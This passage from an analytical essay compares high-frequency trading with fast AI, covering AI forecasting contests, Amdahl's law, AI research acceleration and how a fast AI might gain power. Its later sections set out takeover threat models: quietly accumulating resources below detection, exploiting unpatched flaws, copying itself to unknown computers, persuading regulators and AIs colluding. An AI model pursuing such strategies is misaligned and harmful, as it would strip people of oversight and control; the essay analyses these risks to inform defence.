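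The most direct use of HFT in the debate came in July 2026, in the discussion under Alexander's earlier post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Alexander had suggested that AI could make money in prediction markets even if it forecast no better than the best people. A person might spend hours finding a mispriced question and working out the odds, and then manage to invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI could bet on hundreds of questions a week.

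One reader objected that if every trader had such an AI, the opportunities would disappear immediately, and that chaos would limit the machines' forecasts just as it limits people's. Another answered that the world produces new information every second, so new opportunities would keep appearing and the machines would take them before a person could react. This reader added that high-frequency traders already did much the same, so markets might not change much.

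Alexander argued that somebody always removes a price difference, but that it matters who does it and how quickly. If traders already corrected prices to within 0.01 per cent in milliseconds, someone could still get fairly rich by correcting them to within 0.001 per cent in nanoseconds.

A reader who works as a high-frequency trader disagreed, writing that getting faster does not necessarily mean making more money, because of the bid-ask spread, trading fees and the risk that a bet will not pay out as expected. Suppose the best buyer of a contract that pays $1 offers 20 cents and the best seller asks 80. An AI that correctly puts the chance of a payout at 40 per cent cannot expect to profit by accepting either price. It could offer to buy at 30 cents and sell at 50, as another reader suggested, but a fee of more than 10 cents would wipe out the expected gain. Lost interest could do the same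 if the contract took years to settle.

The London data support the trader's point. An error of 0.01 per cent is less than a third of what it typically cost to accept a standing offer in a FTSE 100 share, though a market maker could still benefit by posting more accurate offers. Trading costs make some price differences not worth correcting, but the fastest trader still has an advantage in correcting the rest.

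Another reader questioned whether an AI's own speed would matter, since people and AI systems would both leave high-frequency trading to small, specialised programs. An AI could then win only by writing better programs or understanding the market better. The forecasting system that Alexander tried took five minutes to answer one question, which might take a human team weeks, but that is still far too slow for high-frequency trading. Five minutes may be fast enough in prediction markets, at least until rivals have similar systems. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that the company's system had already taken most of the easy profits on one market, and that people with similar AIs were beginning to compete for the rest.

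## What forecasting contests and prediction markets show about fast AI

In forecasting contests, people and AI systems predict the same uncertain events. Any limit on prediction applies to both, and the scores show which comes closer to it. Contests reveal much less about speed, because a forecast that took five minutes can score as well as one that took three weeks. Prediction markets reward speed, since the first trader to notice a wrong price can take the profit.

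### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), on the day before the November election superforecasters gave Josh Turek, the Democratic candidate in Iowa, a 52 per cent chance. The price on Polymarket, a large prediction market, implied 43 per cent. Turek won, so the scores were:

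- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.52)² = 0.230
- Polymarket: (1 − 0.43)² = 0.325

A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. (The scores from Tetlock's contest come from an older version that also counts the error on "no", which doubles every number.)

One race cannot show that 52 per cent was the better forecast. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is:

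q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is irreducible error, so only (p − q)² depends on the forecaster. If Turek's true chance was 48 per cent, the superforecasters could expect to beat Polymarket by 0.0009, about a hundredth of the gap that the actual result produced. Skill therefore outweighs luck only over many questions.

Over 16 Senate races, the superforecasters' average score was 15 to 17 per cent lower (lower is better) than Polymarket's, depending on the result in Alaska, which was still too close to call. But the races were not independent tests, because a good night for one party could affect many of them. The superforecasters gave the Democrats better chances than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and the party's good night made them right in all four. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells superforecasters' services.

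### The Metaculus Cup

The forecasting site Metaculus holds a contest each season in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026 people took the top two places, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in early summer Metaculus's users put the chance of an AI winning the next contest at 15 per cent. In September AI systems took the top two places. This was the first AI win, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

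*Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (Eclibra, 2026), an article by an AI agent, reports that the London company Mantic won a contest with a field of 676 and about 60 questions. With so many entrants and so few questions, the winner needs luck as well as skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the standings from 20 August, which had Mantic's bot in fifth place. One of Preseen's bots had dropped to about 40th by midsummer, and only two of the people who finished in the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

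De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, which compares bots with professional forecasters and is less affected by luck. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The organisers hid the professionals' answers from the bots. They picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer and combined their forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. They combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

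For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

The table gives the scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better than the bots. For each score, the last column gives the probability that the professionals would have given to an event that occurred if the bots had given it 50 per cent.

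| Round | Bots' average score per question | Professionals' equivalent of the bots' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 56.0% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59.7% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 61.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 per cent of the time, but that doesn't prove they are equal. In spring, the margin of error ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

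Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals outranked every bot in spring, and professionals took the top four places in summer. The gap between the teams was smaller, probably because different bots make different mistakes, which partly cancel when the organisers combine their forecasts. In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

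### ForecastBench and the price in the question

AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026. Half of the test's questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices or economic statistics. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often need judgement about a one-off event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. By July a system from Cassi AI had also moved ahead of superforecasters on the market questions, though not by enough to rule out chance.

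On the market questions, entrants see what the price was ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much this helps. The scores below are for these questions, on an index where 100 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own simple AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
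| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the simple models did hardly better than answering 50 per cent to every question. With the price, they would still have scored better by copying it. Of 527 entries with enough results to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the price before a correction for the number of tests, but no entry was after it. The superforecasters also had the price, and their score rests on only 57 market questions from a single day in July 2024.

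Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI which relies on market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves. Such an AI could match the market indefinitely without detecting when it was wrong. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts in response to dramatic news and turned out to be right.

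### Has the prediction about AI forecasting failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting has held up so far, since Metaculus's team of professionals has not clearly lost to the bots. Finishing first in a Cup is much weaker evidence of superior forecasting than clearly beating that team would be, because someone would finish first even if all the entrants were equally good. None of these contests covers only geopolitics.

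The prediction is riskier than it looked in mid-2025, when the bots trailed by 20 points. It will now stay true only if AI stops improving at about the level it has just reached. Two scores near zero in a row could mean that AI has stopped improving or that it is about to pass the professionals, and the one-point change between spring and summer is too small to tell which. The best of Metaculus's own bots in spring used GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. In July 2026 Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

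### Making money without better forecasts

Alexander asked an AI system from FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave an estimate of 7 per cent and listed 212 sources. This cost $8, while a team of superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars. Preseen's system estimated 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody can check these answers until 2040, but they are close enough that a bettor would do much the same with any of them.

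Suppose the AI's speed lets it find 300 good bets a week while a person finds five, and each bet makes $50 on average. The AI then averages $15,000 a week and the person $250. The AI's income is also steadier, like that of a market maker with many trades. If the bets are independent, its ratio of average profit to risk is nearly eight times the person's.

A founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, which would mean doubling the money about every two weeks. Alexander credits the AI's speed and diligence as well as its accuracy, and thinks AI may have a particular advantage in finance, where one of Preseen's bots beat every human entrant in a Metaculus contest.

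A trader with no advantage, betting at fair prices, has at most one chance in 57,000 of turning $35 into $2 million, because the expected value of the money stays at $35. Luck is therefore not a good explanation for a single account considered alone. But if tens of thousands of people tried something similar, one of them might well succeed by luck, and a blogger would hear about that one.

If the money had kept doubling at the same rate, it would have passed $100 billion after another seven months. The founder ruled this out because the easy profits on Kalshi were already gone. The money had doubled mostly while the stake was small enough to bet on a few mispriced questions. As in sniping, the total profit available did not grow with the money invested.

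This is one person's report on one very successful system. To find out how a typical trading bot performs, a researcher would need the records of every automated account on Kalshi or Polymarket, including those that lost money. Separating the effects of speed and accuracy would take an experiment, such as giving two accounts the same forecasts and making one wait a day before betting.

Contest scores are a poor substitute for trading records, because a forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 54 per cent. An AI that puts the chance at 60 per cent is off by six points, while the price is off by four. But the AI will buy, and each contract it buys for 50 cents is worth 54 cents on average. Some of the 442 entries that did worse than the market on ForecastBench might therefore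 have made money by trading, before fees and the spread.

According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million questions on four platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some important areas. If events priced at 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time, a bot can't profit just by betting on all of them, so it would still have to know something about particular questions.

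### How much better could forecasts get?

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander estimates what the best possible AI could add, using a scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Professional superforecasters score about 35, and the best human team perhaps 40 to 50.

The table shows how well AI would forecast if it improved on the best people by as much as each of three earlier advances improved on what came before. The third column gives the AI's average forecast for events that the market priced at 50 per cent and that later happened. The last column gives its expected Brier score on all questions the market priced at 50 per cent, if its probabilities are accurate. Each percentage point added to the average forecast lowers this score by 0.005 from the market's 0.25.

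| Earlier advance | Score out of 100 | Average forecast for an event that happens | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| From professional superforecasters to Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| From the best human chess players to the best machines | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

Even the chess version, which is the hardest to defend, leaves about three quarters of the market's error in place. Machines can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three, which is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and then triples the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. Some of his early readers objected that a chess program can play itself millions of times, whereas a forecaster has to wait for events. Alexander replied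 that this affects how hard such an AI is to build, not how good one could be. But chess involves no chance, so the gap between human and perfect play doesn't show how much of an election depends on it.

Daniel Reeves's case for a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy rests on the small lead that prediction markets had over simple models in 2010. Reeves and his colleagues anticipated the objection that sports leagues keep games close on purpose, so they repeated the American football test using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, a little over a third of the total. In those games, the best prediction market's typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a model that used only home advantage and the teams' records.

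Alexander later asked an AI coding tool to repeat the study with recent sports bets on Polymarket and Kalshi. It reported almost the same small lead, although these markets are far larger than those of 2010. Alexander could not follow the tool's reasoning and does not vouch for the result. If the result is right, much more money and attention have barely improved sports forecasts, as Reeves would expect if their accuracy is near a ceiling.

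The limit on forecasting accuracy probably differs between subjects. Alexander suggests that someone who fully understood both AI and economics might predict almost perfectly whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. If so, very capable forecasters could outperform others most on questions that no contest can score for decades.

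## When the lesson from trading applies to a fast AI

An AI that forecasts about as well as a team of professionals, but in minutes instead of weeks, is close to the competitor described in the argument from trading. According to step 4 of that argument, such an AI could keep an advantage over slower people outside financial markets too. But speed is unusually useful on an exchange, because a trading program doesn't have to wait for anyone between seeing a price and sending an order, can repeat a small bet thousands of times a day, and always finds offers that slower firms have left in the order book. Other contests have only some of these features.

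### How much of a project speeds up

Suppose thinking takes up a share f of the time a project needs, and an AI thinks k times faster than the people it replaces. The rest takes as long as before, so the project now needs (1 − f) + f/k of its old time. It speeds up by a factor of:

1/((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows what it implies.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
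|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design. If producing candidate designs takes a fifth of the total time, a tool that does it 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235. The paper also notes that a team can save time by overlapping stages, such as checking one design while producing the next.

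During a trading race, almost everything a firm does is computing or sending messages, so f is close to 1. Someone developing a drug or building a factory has to wait for patients to respond or concrete to set, and an AI would have to wait too. That counts against applying the lesson from trading to such projects. But where the first to finish wins, a small speedup may be enough. A ten-year project sped up by a factor of only 1.25 finishes two years early.

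Current AI agents work faster than people, at least on tasks they can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the software tasks they complete, largely because they need fewer steps. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people across several occupations and found that agents took 88.3 per cent less time on tasks both completed, making them about 8.5 times as fast. Neither comparison includes the time lost when an agent fails. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail on 75 per cent of one kind of complex coding task.

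The advantage shrinks further when somebody has to check the work. OpenAI announced in 2025 that AI models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that this figure covers only the model's own working time. *GDPval* (2025), the paper behind the announcement, also considers a more realistic arrangement, in which an expert reviews the output, asks the model to try again if needed, and does the task by hand if that fails. Under that arrangement, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Newer models need fewer retries, but Lijo calculates that review time would have limited even a perfect model to a speedup of 3.6 times.

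Lijo also works out how much checking is worthwhile, assuming that an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if missed. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. Above that level, cutting the error rate to a tenth of its value saves only about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. To be 95 per cent confident that a model's error rate had fallen below 0.85 per cent, its users would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

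An AI acting without permission would not wait for a human reviewer, so the limit of 3.6 would not apply. It would still have to spend time finding its own mistakes or suffer their consequences.

### Evidence from AI research

The best current evidence on how much AI speeds up a whole field of work comes from AI research. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI had sped up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses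 that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to assess.

If the whole field is moving twice as fast, individual researchers must have sped up much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much:

1. AI systems improve partly because of better algorithms and partly because companies train them on more computers. If only the algorithms are advancing faster, they must advance two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
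2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need computers. If the two matter equally, researchers must work between four and nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls the final figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

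Cotra's model and Amdahl's formula can both turn a large gain in thinking speed into a small gain overall, but their results differ as thinking gets faster still. In the second of Cotra's steps, researchers who work ten times as fast find better algorithms 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10). Amdahl's formula gives the same result if thinking takes 76 per cent of the time. If the researchers work 100 times as fast, the pace of discovery under Amdahl's formula rises to only 4 times its original rate, because experiments take as long as ever. In Cotra's model it rises to 10 times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, because fast researchers can make up for scarce computers by choosing better experiments.

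It is unclear which is closer to the truth. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers were producing more code and running more experiments, but that "many potential bottlenecks" would keep overall progress from rising as quickly. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of obstacles from the public version. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence on computing power mixed. A shortage of computers could prevent runaway progress if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody knows whether they must.

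Expectations about the pace of progress have been rising. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters gave only an 18 per cent chance that progress in the next few years would reach three times the normal pace, with six years' worth made in two, even if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already about twice the earlier pace.

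Speed can also be useful even if no single project finishes sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that people must still supply a project's new ideas, which limits how fast it can go, but that they can use agents to take on more routine work in the same time. Similarly, Virtu's steady profits came partly from trading thousands of securities at once.

### Many small bets or one large one

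Virtu makes money almost every day because luck averages out over millions of trades. An AI's attempt to seize power might be a single bet. If it failed, people would presumably shut the AI down before it could make enough attempts for luck to average out.

The difference is easy to calculate. Suppose a gambler wins each even-money bet with a probability of 51 per cent and wants to double a stake before losing it all. If each bet is 1/n of the original stake, the chance of success is:

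1/(1 + (0.49/0.51)ⁿ)

| Size of each bet | Chance of doubling the stake | Average number of bets needed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stake | 51% | 1 |
| A tenth | 60% | 99 |
| A hundredth | 98% | 4,820 |
| A thousandth | Over 99.99% | 50,000 |

The advantage on each bet is the same in every row. Someone who places one bet a day needs about 13 years to make 4,820 bets, while a program that places one a second needs 80 minutes. Speed lets a trader turn a slight advantage into a near certainty of coming out ahead, but it doesn't help someone who has to stake everything on a single bet.

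Skill can still matter in a single contest. Kahneman and Klein, as quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describe poker and warfare as activities that are uncertain but in which the best moves reliably improve the chance of success. A war also consists of many smaller decisions, and a commander who corrects mistakes sooner may do better. But people and machines both need prompt, clear feedback to learn which moves are best. Weather forecasters get it every day and become good at forecasting, while intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right. A trading program gets feedback on a trade within seconds. An AI planning to take power could practise parts of its plan, but not the whole plan.

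Instead of starting with the large bet, the AI could plausibly first build up money, computers and influence through many small gains, each too minor to provoke a response. The trading example is most relevant in this case. But small gains tend to run out, as the easy bets on Kalshi did. The AI would have to keep finding new sources of income, and people would have more time to notice what it was doing.

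Money might improve the AI's chances in a later confrontation without making success certain. If it raised the chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent, the AI would still have a 40 per cent chance of failing. But the AI might never need a confrontation if people kept handing it control of more activities because it did them well.

Repeated attempts could also come from many AI systems that each try once. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 1 per cent chance of success, and people did not improve their defences after failures, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 per cent. So defenders have a strong reason to use early failures to improve their defences.

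### What slow parties leave exposed

A sniper needs somebody else's stale quote. The nearest equivalent in computing is a known software flaw that users have not yet repaired. When the software's maker publishes a repair, called a patch, attackers also learn that the flaw exists. From then on, attackers and users both respond to public news, as snipers and the market maker do after a jump in the futures price.

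Many users are slow to patch software flaws. The American telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. According to CyberScoop, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the critical flaws on the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting flaws has overtaken stolen credentials as attackers' most common way in, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report.

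Attackers, meanwhile, have become much quicker. In 2018 they began using a flaw an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the average for 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before a patch was available. The report comes from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, which bases its figures on the break-ins it investigates.

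Adding the 43 days to the seven does not show that a typical flaw is open to attack for 50 days, because the two figures measure different things. Mandiant's is the average time of the first attack, counting only flaws that attackers used. Verizon's is the median time organisations took to finish repairs. A few flaws that attackers used long before anyone else knew of them could also be enough to make Mandiant's average negative.

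The negative figure also weakens the comparison with sniping. An attacker who uses a flaw before the software's maker knows about it has private information, and installing patches faster would not help the victim. Such an attacker resembles the informed trader in Glosten and Milgrom's model more than a trader racing to act on public news.

Even after a patch is public, an attacker needs to act before the victim installs it, but not before every other attacker. Only one sniper can buy a stale offer on an exchange, whereas many attackers can use the same flaw against different victims, and sometimes against the same one. If a victim takes 43 days to install the patch, an attacker who needs a day to prepare loses only about 2 per cent more of that time than one who needs an hour. Extreme speed would become valuable only if users began to install patches within hours.

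Some attacks do depend on speed. In 2022, a group that had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to pass its access to a second group, such as one that holds data to ransom. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. That leaves defenders little time to respond to a minor alert before the intrusion becomes serious. Spies, by contrast, gain from patience. In the espionage and North Korean cases that Kutscher describes, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

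None of these figures shows what a fast AI could do. Mandiant found that most successful break-ins in 2025 still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures. But its data predate the strongest current models, and slow repair would leave the same openings for AI systems as for people. Defenders can use AI too, and it may write a patch quickly. But if a hospital has to test the patch and wait for a quiet night to install it, Amdahl's law limits the hospital as much as anyone else.

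Most investors hardly notice what sniping costs them, but they would trade less or insist on new rules if it cost them 5 per cent of what they trade. Similarly, an AI that took a little from many people might meet hardly any resistance for a long time. If it took a lot, its victims would have a reason to disconnect their computers, withdraw their money or change the law, but they would have to notice in time and still be able to act.

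### One fast AI or several

A lone fast AI would be in a stronger position than any real trading firm, because it could take every opportunity that depended on speed. With several equally fast AIs, each would win less often and might use most of its gains to keep up with the others. People would not necessarily be safe just because no single AI was ahead.

The model of sniping shows why this does not follow. In the earlier example, extra competitors used up the firms' profits, but investors still paid 4p per minute. Similarly, if several AIs competed to acquire land or computers that people were too slow to defend, their rivalry would mainly decide which AI got them.

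Competition helps people when the competitors want their business, as it helped investors on the Canadian exchange Alpha. AI systems that sold legal advice or medical research would likewise have to offer people a good deal, as long as people had something the AIs wanted in return. Rival AIs might also expose each other's misconduct. But they might instead agree to share the gains among themselves, which would make the AIs more equal without making people better off.

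People with fast tools of their own, such as those in a human-led firm that uses AI, can compete if they don't have to approve every step. Suppose an AI needs one second for each step and a person needs one minute to approve it. The AI then spends 98 per cent of its time waiting, and an identical AI with no supervisor completes 61 steps in the time the supervised one takes to complete one. High-frequency firms avoid this delay by setting limits in advance. This works when a sensible limit is easy to state, such as the largest position a program may hold. Setting limits is harder for a task such as negotiating a merger, where the danger may lie in a detail that nobody thought to forbid.

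### Can a temporary lead become permanent?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, in blog posts later collected as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. A lead tends to grow if past wins make future wins easier, or if seizing and holding a resource costs much less than it is worth. It tends to shrink if rivals can copy the leader, if the leader depends on others for supplies, or if society limits how much anyone may win.

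Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 they gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with video conferencing and linked text. They were years ahead, but they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and never came to dominate the field. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community in addition to a few great insights. Yudkowsky thought an AI would differ because it could directly improve itself. He added that an AI that took over poorly defended computers across the internet might then be able to defend them against other AIs.

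High-frequency trading gives some support to each side. Spread Networks' cable led for only a few years before rivals could use something faster, but the same few firms in Stockholm stayed on top for five years. No firm gained a runaway lead. Winning a race brings in money but doesn't stop other firms from entering the next one, and a firm whose signals already travel at close to the speed of light can buy little more speed.

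An AI developer may have much more room to improve. Suppose a rival stays exactly six months behind the leader. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, the leader is always 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every three months, the same delay makes the leader 4 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. Faster progress can therefore widen a lead even when the rival copies every advance as quickly as before.

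How much this matters depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating the recent trend puts superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, within a year. But a shortage of computers for experiments could slow the leader and let others catch up. A lead in capability would become permanent only if the leader used it to take something a later rival could not take back.

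### Fast mistakes

Speed multiplies errors as well as profits. Knight Capital, then one of the largest market makers in American shares, missed one of its eight servers when it installed new trading software. On 1 August 2012, a signal meant for the new software switched on an old, unused program on that server. The program kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. The SEC later found that 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, more than Virtu's trading income for all of 2013.

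Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, the system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the old program run on those as well. Outside investors rescued Knight within days. The next year it merged with another trading firm to form KCG, which Virtu later bought.

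The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 happened without a comparable malfunction. A fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume doubles from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a 9 per cent target rises from 900 to 1,800, even if no new buyer has appeared.

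American market regulators found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. That was long enough for buyers to return, and the price began to recover. Some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices, from a penny to $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

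Both events suggest that a fast AI could do great damage before anyone understood what was happening, whether or not it wanted power. They also suggest that an AI that did want power might ruin its own plans with a mistake. A more capable AI should make fewer errors than Knight's old program, but people may also trust it with more, and other AIs may not catch its mistakes. Lijo had one AI check financial briefs that another had written. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none.

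Markets have unusually good remedies for trading mistakes. An exchange can immediately stop all trading in a contract, and it can cancel trades afterward. Few other institutions can halt their operations within seconds, and some harms, such as those from a release of poison gas, can't be reversed.

### Why fast traders gained income but not control

If speed brought power in general, high-frequency firms should have become far more powerful than they are. One reason they haven't is that the available profit is small. Sniping was worth an estimated $4.8 billion in 2018, less than a hundredth of one per cent of world economic output. The firms could not grow by repeating the same trade on a larger scale, and buying stale offers quickly doesn't help anyone run a steel mill or win an election.

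High-frequency traders also depend on other people's permission. A trading program can act only through an exchange, which can disconnect it, and courts and regulators can take away its owner's profits. Rule changes can reduce the value of its speed. These limits would apply to an AI that worked through accounts and computers belonging to people who could switch it off. They would be weaker for an AI that could copy itself to computers its owners did not know about, or that was good at persuading regulators.

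A general AI could also move from one activity to the next, which a trading program cannot. Within about a decade, high-frequency firms' programs replaced almost all the people who had made markets on trading floors, because the programs were faster and cheaper. Nobody had to force those people out. If AI systems did the same in thousands of other jobs, each step might look just as harmless, yet people could end up running very little of the economy.

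They might also find it hard to reverse. An exchange can easily disconnect one high-frequency firm, because others will take over its trading. Disconnecting all such firms at once would leave investors with few offers to trade against, since the people who used to make those offers have gone.
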